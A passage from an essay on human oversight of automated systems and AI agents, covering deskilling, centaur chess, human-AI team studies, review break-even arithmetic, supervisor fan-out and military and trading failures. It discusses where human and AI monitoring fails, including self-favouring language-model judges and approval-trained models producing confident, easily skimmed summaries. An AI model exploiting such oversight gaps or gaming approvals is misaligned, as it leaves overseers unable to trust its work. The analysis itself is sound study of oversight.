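In the last and most important study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

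Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure was in a plant valve and the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. In the awareness test, operators had to say which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, which fits the trade-off.

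The objection about the valve is the most damaging. The result suggests that a more automated assistant doesn't stop professionals from handling faults in the plant. That is reassuring for a company whose agent keeps working while something else breaks, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the agent itself is wrong. The ratings are harder to weigh, because experienced operators may sense a danger that one experiment is too small to reveal, or they may just dislike the software. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

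### Kaber's defence of levels

Researchers also disagree about whether designers should use levels of automation at all. David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on them since the 1990s, accepts that the experiments conflict. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he still finds the levels handy, thinks they are the best that researchers can offer designers, and wants more detailed versions rather than a fresh start. They answer that more detail won't fix a faulty concept, and cite a US aviation report on several airlines that wrote fixed levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated.

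Thomas Sheridan, who helped invent the ten-level scale, was also doubtful. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable and that design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, offers a useful way to think about lost skill by dividing road hazards into three groups. Driver-assistance systems already handle the frequent, simple ones. Drivers can still handle a middle group if they take over in time, and engineers hope to automate these next. Neither drivers nor the systems can handle the most complex hazards. Relying on the car for simple hazards gives drivers less practice, so they may lose the ability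 to deal with the middle group before engineers have automated it, leaving a period when neither drivers nor cars handle those hazards well.

The answer therefore depends on whether the machine improves faster than people lose their skill. Kaber gives no measurements of either rate. AI agents have improved much faster than cars, so in programming the machine may take over the middle group before people lose the skill. But its supervisors would then be responsible only for the hardest cases, which are the ones Bainbridge worried about.

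### Evidence of lost skill with AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

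The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could explain part of the change. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, and they might break that habit faster than they could relearn a skill.

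If the result holds up, it weakens the advice to keep people choosing actions. These doctors still held the instrument and made every decision, and the AI only helped them spot growths. Choosing actions may keep people aware of the situation without preserving their ability to notice things unaided. But the study did not measure supervision directly, and a doctor who finds fewer growths alone could still be good at spotting the ones the AI misses.

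Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use AI a lot look for evidence less often, consider fewer alternatives and get less practice at the underlying work. They need those abilities to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. They also cite early evidence of weaker connections in brain activity among people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence is much less relevant to supervision, because someone who thinks less about an essay that a model helped write has not necessarily become worse at thinking.

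The decline in careful review could feed on itself, because developers often train AI models on people's approvals and ratings. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This happens whenever approvals don't match what is correct, even if nobody intends it.

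One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to approve actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply shows that the new task is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence is about people who used AI to do a task, so it better supports the claim that using AI makes people worse overseers than the claim that overseeing AI does.

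### Skills for each placement

Different placements draw on different skills, so a company has to decide what it wants to preserve before it pays for training. The retailer's database clean-up might need the following:

| The person's role | Skills needed | What is likely to fade | What might preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out each action | Running the commands and noticing odd results | Little, because the work is also the practice | The job itself |
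| Approves each action | Recognising a wrong step from its description | A feel for what normal data look like | Regular clean-ups without the agent |
| Sets limits | Knowing how such jobs go wrong and how an action could slip past a rule | Knowledge of recent faults | Investigating some of the stopped cases in full |
| Chooses goals and plans | Knowing what the company needs and what is feasible | A sense of which options exist and what they involve | Writing a plan before seeing the agent's |

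Losing hands-on skill to automation matters least for the manager who chooses the goal, because that choice depends on knowing the company rather than the commands. But a manager who no longer has any idea how the database works can't tell an impossible plan from a difficult one. People at the policy level probably need some familiarity with the work, but not fluency in it.

### Practice, rotation and simulation

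The most direct remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Some workers want this too. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

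Doing some jobs by hand for practice slows the work proportionally more as the agent gets faster. If a job takes *k* times as long by hand as with the agent, and people do a share *s* of jobs by hand, the average job takes 1 + *s*(*k* − 1) times as long as it would if the agent did them all. With one job in ten done by hand, that is 1.7 times as long when *k* is 8 and 5.9 times as long when *k* is 50. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop the practice just when the agent has taken over most of the work. Bainbridge similarly foresaw that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

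Simulation takes less time because the exercises can be short and concentrate on failures. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. The retailer's engineers could practise finding and repairing damage in an old copy of the database with false dates, missing legal-hold marks and a half-finished clean-up.

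Simulations can't include faults that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems rather than fixed responses. She also noted the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors, and giving people who miss them a break, a rotation or retraining. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, but telling them afterwards which errors were planted should prevent most of that loss of trust.

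Another remedy from Mitchell and colleagues is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. This gives them practice and prevents anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. But Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer as well.

Better displays can't fully replace practice either. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that showing people what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual plant components. They did not find this benefit when the automation carried out procedures itself, which is closer to what an AI agent does. Bainbridge had also suggested that people might learn less about a process if the display is so clear that they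 never have to think about it.

None of these remedies is enough for people who never had the skill. Rotation lets experienced engineers practice work they already know, but newcomers need months of ordinary jobs to learn it, including many that an agent could do better. A company that wants competent supervisors in ten years has to treat some of today's work as training and accept that this work will be slower.

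### Telling lost skill from lost awareness

A better version of the nuclear experiment could settle much of the dispute about professionals. The procedure software itself would have to fail, for example by recommending a wrong step or stopping halfway. The researchers would pause the simulator to ask crews whether particular valves were open, and would also measure routine performance. They would need enough crews to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If crews with the most automation recovered as well as those with the least, the lumberjack effect would seem to result from simple tasks and inexperienced people.

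Measuring loss of skill would take a longer study. A hospital group or software company could randomly assign experienced staff to work for a year with AI all the time, with AI except for one day a week, with AI plus one day a week of simulator training, or without AI. Every three months, each person would do a job unaided, look for planted errors in an AI system's work, and take over a half-finished job. Some would take over at once, and others would first get half an hour to read the records. If the half hour restored their performance, they had lost track of the job rather than forgotten how to do it.

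The most important comparison is between how well people do the job and how well they check it. If they became worse at the job but still found as many planted errors, people who no longer do the work could supervise it, and a company could save the cost of practice. If both abilities declined together, results from the groups with unaided days and simulator training would show whether either remedy was worth paying for. Each group would need to check about 350 planted errors per round to distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 30%. That is about six each for sixty people, and more would be needed if results from the same person tend to be similar. Trainees would need a separate, longer trial to test whether they ever acquire the skill.

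## What does a person add once the machine is better at the task?

A supervisor who practices regularly may keep their skills but can still be worse at the job than the machine. A person who reviews the work of a machine that is better than they are will remove some mistakes and introduce others. Whether the person should stay involved, and at which level, depends on how often they do each and how serious the mistakes are.

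Chess offers an unusually long record of this problem. Players have competed alongside computers in "centaur" teams since 1998, and in that time the computers have gone from useful assistants to far stronger players than any person.

### Centaur teams in chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls that the players could check the tactical consequences of each move on the computer, which let them concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

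A columnist for The Independent wrote that the only decent chess in the match came in a five-minute play-off, when neither player had time to use a laptop. The match suggests that a machine can make two players more equal, but it gives no evidence that a person improves a machine, because no computer played alone. Both players still chose every move, so they were working at the action level.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster and a strong colleague by 2.5 to 1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of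 the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points above them. By the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about three points in a thousand games, so the amateurs' own chess strength can't explain the result.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually shortlisted three moves or fewer, based on their own experience or on agreement among their engines (programs that evaluate chess positions). Each player then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and they sometimes overruled all the engines. In one game of the final, nearly every engine's top choice was a pawn push, but they moved their queen because this would force the opponent's queen to a worse square.

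The pair did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of practice games, and they used it after a database of their opponent's past games suggested it would be unfamiliar. Choosing an opening to suit an opponent is a policy-level decision. When the opponent began to take two or three minutes over each move, the pair took this, without any help from the engines, as a sign that they had guessed right.

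Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process can beat a strong player with a worse one. The result fits his conclusion, but it came from one tournament with a four-game final, so it could have been luck.

### Centaurs against engines in 2014

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that centaurs generally did better than computers alone between 2005 and 2008. Their advantage was larger when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare. By 2014, a new generation of engines had made it less clear whether centaurs were still better.

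That year's tournament had thirty entrants, who could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines 53.5 to 42.5 in games between the two. The centaurs' 56% score corresponds to a small lead of about 40 rating points, and part of it was luck, because they had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so an equal split would have given them about 54%. Against a private engine on very powerful hardware, they only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

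Even the engines that played alone relied on a person, who had chosen the engine and prepared its opening book, the stock of moves it plays without calculating. The 2014 games were therefore between people who intervened during play and people who only prepared for it, and those who intervened scored only about four percentage points above even. Some of that advantage may have come from extra computers rather than judgement, since centaurs could run several at once.

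People who intervened decided how long to think, which lines deserved deeper analysis, and which of several equally rated moves to play. They could also trust the engines too much. Erdogan Günes missed a winning attack because several engines rated it as a draw, and he traded pieces into an equal ending instead. His opponent had already noticed the winning move while watching a different engine.

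Preparation and teamwork still helped somewhat. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that Anson Williams and a team of helpers won the event. The team included a leading compiler of opening books, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014). But the runner-up, Alcala, competed without a team.

### Correspondence chess now

Correspondence chess games can last more than a year, and the rules let players use any engine. Players have plenty of time to improve on the engine's moves, but they now rarely win.

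In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses. One of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, before players had useful engines, with twelve more wins than losses.

Edwards used to win by doing more research than opponents. In one game, the chess engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn, but the defender could draw by setting up a blockade. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning ending too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. Newer engines that use neural networks then closed most of these gaps within about two years. In the world final, Edwards tried to force an opponent's pawn forward one square at a time to weaken the position behind it. The first step took 37 moves. The next would have needed more than 50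 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is grounds for a draw under the rules, so Edwards tried something else, and the game was still drawn.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

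| Period | What people mainly did | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| León, 1998 | Planned and chose each move while computers checked tactics | Action | Topalov, who had lost 4–0 without computers, drew 3–3 |
| Freestyle, 2005 | Prepared openings, shortlisted moves and judged between engines | Policy and action | Two amateurs beat grandmaster teams |
| Freestyle, 2014 | Prepared openings, directed the engines' analysis and settled close choices | Policy and action | Centaurs scored 56% against engines |
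| Correspondence, 2025–2026 | Researched openings and looked for very long plans | Mostly policy | Nearly all draws |

As engines improved, the most useful human work moved from single moves to preparation and long plans, and then became hard to find there too. This is some evidence against the idea that people can always find useful work at a higher level. But if both sides play almost perfectly, the game is drawn whether a person adds a good idea or a harmless second-best move, so the draws don't show that people make the engines worse.

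### A review of 106 experiments

Chess is only one game, and most work lacks its exact rules. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together.

The combinations beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But anyone choosing between a person, a machine and a team also wants to know whether the team beats its better member. On average it did not:

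| Experiments included | Team compared with the better of person or AI, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

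The gain for creative work rests on only 34 results, so it could be zero, but the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks are easier to divide between a person and a machine. For example, a person can supply the idea for a picture and let the machine fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

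A person who chooses when to trust the machine can make the results better or worse than the machine's own. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI system that was right 73% of the time. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When the same researchers had people identify birds with an AI system that was also right 73% of the time, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To explain this pattern, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

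In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles management by consent, so the results apply most directly to the action level. The AI's explanations and statements of confidence made no significant difference.

The averages call for caution because they hide very large differences between experiments. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types, and they doubt that findings from one type apply to another. For example, a guard who checks a face-recognition match at a door has little in common with two people and an AI system on a reconnaissance flight. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also predate today's agents. If machines have since overtaken people on more tasks, those tasks now belong in the bottom row of the table, and combining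 people and machines in the old way would probably produce worse results than before.

### Dividing medical work in advance

A hospital can avoid much of this problem by deciding beforehand who does which part. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. The average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, with a range from −0.42 to +0.87, so these experiments don't establish whether dividing the work this way helps.

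The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening tested such an arrangement on more than 100,000 women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest, whereas in standard screening two read every image. Radiologists found more cancers with the software and did about 44% fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of dividing the work. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists improve on what the software would do by itself.

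Doctors and machines can also work separately and pool their answers, so that nobody reads the machine's answer first and then decides whether to overrule it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on some 2,100 written cases. When answers were pooled this way, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Written cases are tidier than real patients, but the result is evidence that the weaker partner can still contribute.

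### A break-even rule for vetoes

How much a person has to catch to be worth keeping as a reviewer is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine acts correctly with probability *p*. A reviewer stops a share *h* of its wrong actions and a share *f* of its right ones. Stopping a wrong action saves *H* on average, and stopping a right one costs *D*. For each action, the reviewer saves (1 − *p*)*hH* and costs *pfD*, so review pays when

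(1 − *p*)*hH* > *pfD*, or *H*/*D* > *pf* / ((1 − *p*)*h*).

Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and a person reviews each action. Assume the reviewer stops 13.6% of wrong actions, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, and 3% of right ones, the share of single actions that Claude Code users reject. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about 14 of the 100 wrong ones and 297 of the 9,900 right ones. For review to do more good than harm, stopping a wrong action would have to prevent, on average, more than about 22 times the harm that stopping a right one causes.

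These rates are only illustrative. They come from different groups of people, and some of the actions that users rejected must have deserved it, so the true share of right actions they stopped is probably below 3%. The pattern matters more than the exact figure. The required ratio rises about tenfold each time the machine's error rate falls to a tenth:

| Machine is right | Required *H*/*D* if the reviewer stops 13.6% of errors | Required *H*/*D* if the reviewer stops 60% of errors |
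|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99% of the time | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% of the time | 220 | 50 |

Both columns assume that the reviewer stops 3% of correct actions and stays equally alert as errors become rarer. The experiments on complacency give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

Review time adds to the cost. If an accounts clerk earns 30 euros an hour and spends 24 seconds on each payment, every review costs 20 cents. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment costs 5 euros in delay and phone calls. For review to break even, each error the clerk stops has to save about 109 euros, or about 256 euros once the clerk's time is included. The clerk's time therefore costs more than the payments stopped by mistake.

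Review can still be worth far more than it costs when an action is irreversible. If a wrong action would destroy data worth 50,000 euros, and the other figures stay the same, review is worth its cost as long as the machine makes at least about one such error in 19,000 actions. The retailer could therefore have good reason to require a person's approval for each permanent deletion, even if the agent is very reliable and the reviewer is mediocre, but no reason to require it for edits that the agent can undo.

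The rule also explains the hotel review result, where both kinds of mistake counted equally, so *H* equalled *D*. Because the machine was right 73% of the time, people had to overrule its wrong answers at least 2.7 times as often as its right ones to break even, and they didn't.

The same calculation applies to plans, with different numbers. One review of a plan can cover hundreds of actions, so the review time per action is tiny. But stopping or rewriting a good plan does more harm than stopping one good command, and people in He and colleagues' experiment made all three perfect plans worse. Moving reviewers to the policy level therefore helps only if they mostly leave good plans alone.

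### Knowledge the machine lacks

A machine can be better at a task and still lack a fact that a person knows. The retailer's lawyers know about the lawsuit and the agent doesn't, however well it writes database queries. In the freestyle final, Cramton and Stephen knew from the clock that their opponent was in an unfamiliar position. A machine can learn such facts if it gets access to more information, but not just by improving at the task. If the retailer gives its agent the legal department's files, the lawyers lose this advantage.

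People who know something the agent doesn't can often use that knowledge better by passing it on than by waiting to veto the agent's actions. A lawyer who tells the agent about the case at the start protects every relevant record, without having to recognise a few dozen names while approving deletions in batches of a thousand. This favours putting people at the policy and constraint levels, except when the fact emerges only during the work, as with the funeral procession that the drone met on its route.

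### Different errors

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent misjudges 1% of payments, and a clerk who doesn't see the agent's verdict misjudges 10%, independently of the agent. In 1,000 payments, they would disagree about 108 times, with the agent right in 99 of those cases and the clerk in nine. Letting the clerk overrule the agent would correct nine errors but introduce 99. But if a colleague investigates all 108 disagreements, the company can find nine of the agent's ten errors without investigating the other 892 payments.

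This works only if the clerk judges before seeing the agent's answer. It also works less well when the person and the machine tend to make the same errors. That seemed to happen in Anthropic's test, where testers were worse at stopping the commands that the classifier also missed.

The second judge can be another machine, which is why centaur players compared several engines. In Günes's game, another engine revealed the winning move. A person has an advantage over a second AI model only while the two models share blind spots that people don't have.

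Language models used as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so a company that has one copy of a model check another copy's report could get confident approval of a report that is wrong. Later models may lose this bias, just as neural-network chess engines closed most of the gaps that Edwards had exploited.

### Authority over the aim

The argument that only people have the authority to set a system's goals doesn't depend on their skill, so a better machine doesn't weaken it. A game of chess can't test this argument, because the rules already set the goal of winning. But correspondence players now have to set a goal outside the game. Nearly every game is drawn, so they have to decide what they want from competitive chess.

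Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, has proposed a new way of scoring draws, and a tournament that began in November 2025 is trying it out. In some draws, the player who finishes with more material gets three points and the other gets one. Critics in the comments on Nickel's article object that this will make players cautious, or suggest that correspondence players could stop using computers instead. An engine could estimate how each rule would change play, but the players would still have to decide whether they prefer bolder games, fewer ties or a contest without machines.

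### Trials that include the machine alone

Experiments often leave out the comparison that matters most here, between a human-AI team and the AI alone. A company that pays many suppliers could make this comparison by randomly assigning each payment to one of four arrangements. In the first, an AI agent would handle the payment alone. In the second, a clerk could veto it. In the third, clerks would tell the agent beforehand what they know about the suppliers but would not review any payments. In the fourth, a clerk and the agent would judge the payment separately, and a colleague would investigate any disagreement.

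Counting the errors that get through would take a very large trial. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and clerks stop 13.6% of its errors, the error rate falls only to about 0.86%. The company would need about 78,000 payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Evaluating the veto alone takes less work, because the break-even rule depends only on the payments that clerks stop. The company could investigate those, around 310 in every 10,000 at the rates above, and add up what each one saved or cost, without having to find the errors the clerks missed.

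Halfway through, the company could give the agent everything the clerks know, including their notes and correspondence with suppliers. If briefing the agent had reduced errors before but no longer did, the clerks had been contributing information rather than judgement. If the clerks' separate judgements still caught errors, they were making different mistakes from the agent, and the company should keep them as independent judges without giving them the last word. If the agent alone did as well as every other group, people would add little to the payments themselves. They would still have to decide whom to pay first when the company is short of cash, and counting correct payments can't test that decision.

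## What can people control when the machine acts faster than they can decide?

A trial of clerks and payments depends on the clerks having time to look. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would then take 100 minutes, so one person can't keep up with one agent, however skilled or alert they are. If limits let 98% of the actions through and refer the other 2% to the person, reviewing those six actions takes two minutes.

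The person saves that time by not deciding on the other 294 actions. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the limits work and on what the machine does when it needs an answer and nobody is available.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots estimate a supervisor's capacity with a formula called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich:

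fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and IT, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to attend to it. An agent that refers one action in fifty works alone for ten minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, so its fan-out is (600 + 20) / 20 = 31. If a person has to approve every action, the neglect time is 12 seconds and the fan-out is 1.6. The fan-out is above 1 even though reviewing an hour of actions at full speed would take 100 minutes, because the formula assumes that the agent waits during each review, which slows it from 300 actions an hour to about 112.

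Measured fan-outs are usually far below 31. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier simulations in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. *FleetScape* (2026) used a variant of the formula for inspection drones, each of which needed a pilot about every 263 seconds. Restarting a charged drone took 5 seconds of attention, flying one by hand took 38 and redrawing a route took 51. These figures imply nine to twelve drones per pilot.

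Fan-out is an average, but requests arrive unevenly, and even unrelated ones sometimes bunch together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling test tubes would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, but warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait is IT × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. If reviews average 20 seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds when the supervisor is busy half the time and three minutes when the supervisor is busy 90% of the time.

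Delays are worse when many requests have the same cause. If 31 payment agents all use the same supplier register and it goes offline, all 31 may request help at once, and the last one waits ten minutes before anyone looks at its request. While it waits, it can stop, carry on or do something safe. The right choice depends on the consequences of a delay, which differ greatly between air defence, share trading and driverless cars.

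### The Patriot shootdowns

An air-defence crew can't stop and wait while a missile is approaching, so the US Army's Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is the veto form of management by exception.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the Patriot missile defence system. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were told not to use automatic mode. But defending against ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for humans to take part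 directly, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode was mostly all-or-none. It had few "decision leverage points", places where the crew could influence what the system would do next.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, on 24 March. The system mistook it for a missile that homes in on radar, and an electronic check failed to identify it as friendly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites a Defense Science Board inquiry that found this check had already performed poorly in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the system's wrong identification. The crew was therefore approving individual actions, but this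 didn't prevent the shootdown. Hawley blames both shootdowns more on the Army's faith in automatic mode, but that explains the second one better.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders let batteries stay in automatic mode but required their launchers to be on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order let the first available launcher fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot. The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

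An Army board recommended a reprimand for the failure to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The commanding general wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley led the Army's work on that problem. The improvised standby rule shows how hard it is to add a limit during a war. As ARI argues, the conditions for meaningful oversight of a weapon are largely fixed once it is in the field.

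### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system gives commanders more choices than Patriot's two modes. Before a threat appears, a ship's commander can activate rules called doctrine statements. Each one describes a kind of target by features such as speed, altitude, range and direction, and specifies whether the system should warn the crew, prepare a shot or fire by itself. A commander might allow automatic fire at fast objects flying just above the water but require approval for anything that flies like an airliner. The crew can also block all firing with a switch. Commanders who use Aegis this way are setting limits in advance, so they have time to think and can adjust the rules for each stretch of sea.

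There is little evidence that Aegis solved Patriot's problem. Ships and land batteries face different traffic, and few Aegis crews have had to fight off missiles in crowded airspace. In December 2024 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

The best-known case in which people made the decision and got it wrong also involved an Aegis ship. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, includes it among its cases. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the captain of the USS Vincennes authorised firing missiles at what the crew believed was an attacking fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code, but crew members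 had reported a descending military aircraft. The inquiry concluded that under stress they had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which was too little time for the crew to discover that they believed something false. Understanding a fault can take far longer than acting on it. At Three Mile Island, Scharre notes, the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

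The inquiry recommended better displays, and the Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress. A rule against firing on climbing aircraft with civilian codes would also have saved the airliner. But an enemy who learned of the rule could imitate an airliner, so the Navy can't rely on a fixed limit in every such case. In the Tornado case, the machine was wrong and the operator agreed with it. Both the Tornado and the Vincennes are reasons not to assume that a person with final approval will correct errors, whether the machine or people make them.

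### Share trading before and after Knight Capital

Stopping does much less harm in share trading, because a late order usually leads to lost money rather than deaths. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gives trading as an example of a field where people can't intervene in time, because the machines act within milliseconds. US regulators rely on two kinds of limit instead.

People can set limits that apply before a trading order reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or number of duplicates. The broker itself must control these checks and review them regularly.

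The second kind stops everyone. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares halts for 15 minutes. The same happens at 13%, but neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. The halts give people time to find out what is happening, and even a very short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic rule in Chicago stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover when trading resumed.

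Rule 15c3-5 was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the last one, which still contained an old, unused function. New orders reactivated that function, which kept sending orders to the market without accounting for those that other traders had already filled. Knight made over four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

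Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second.

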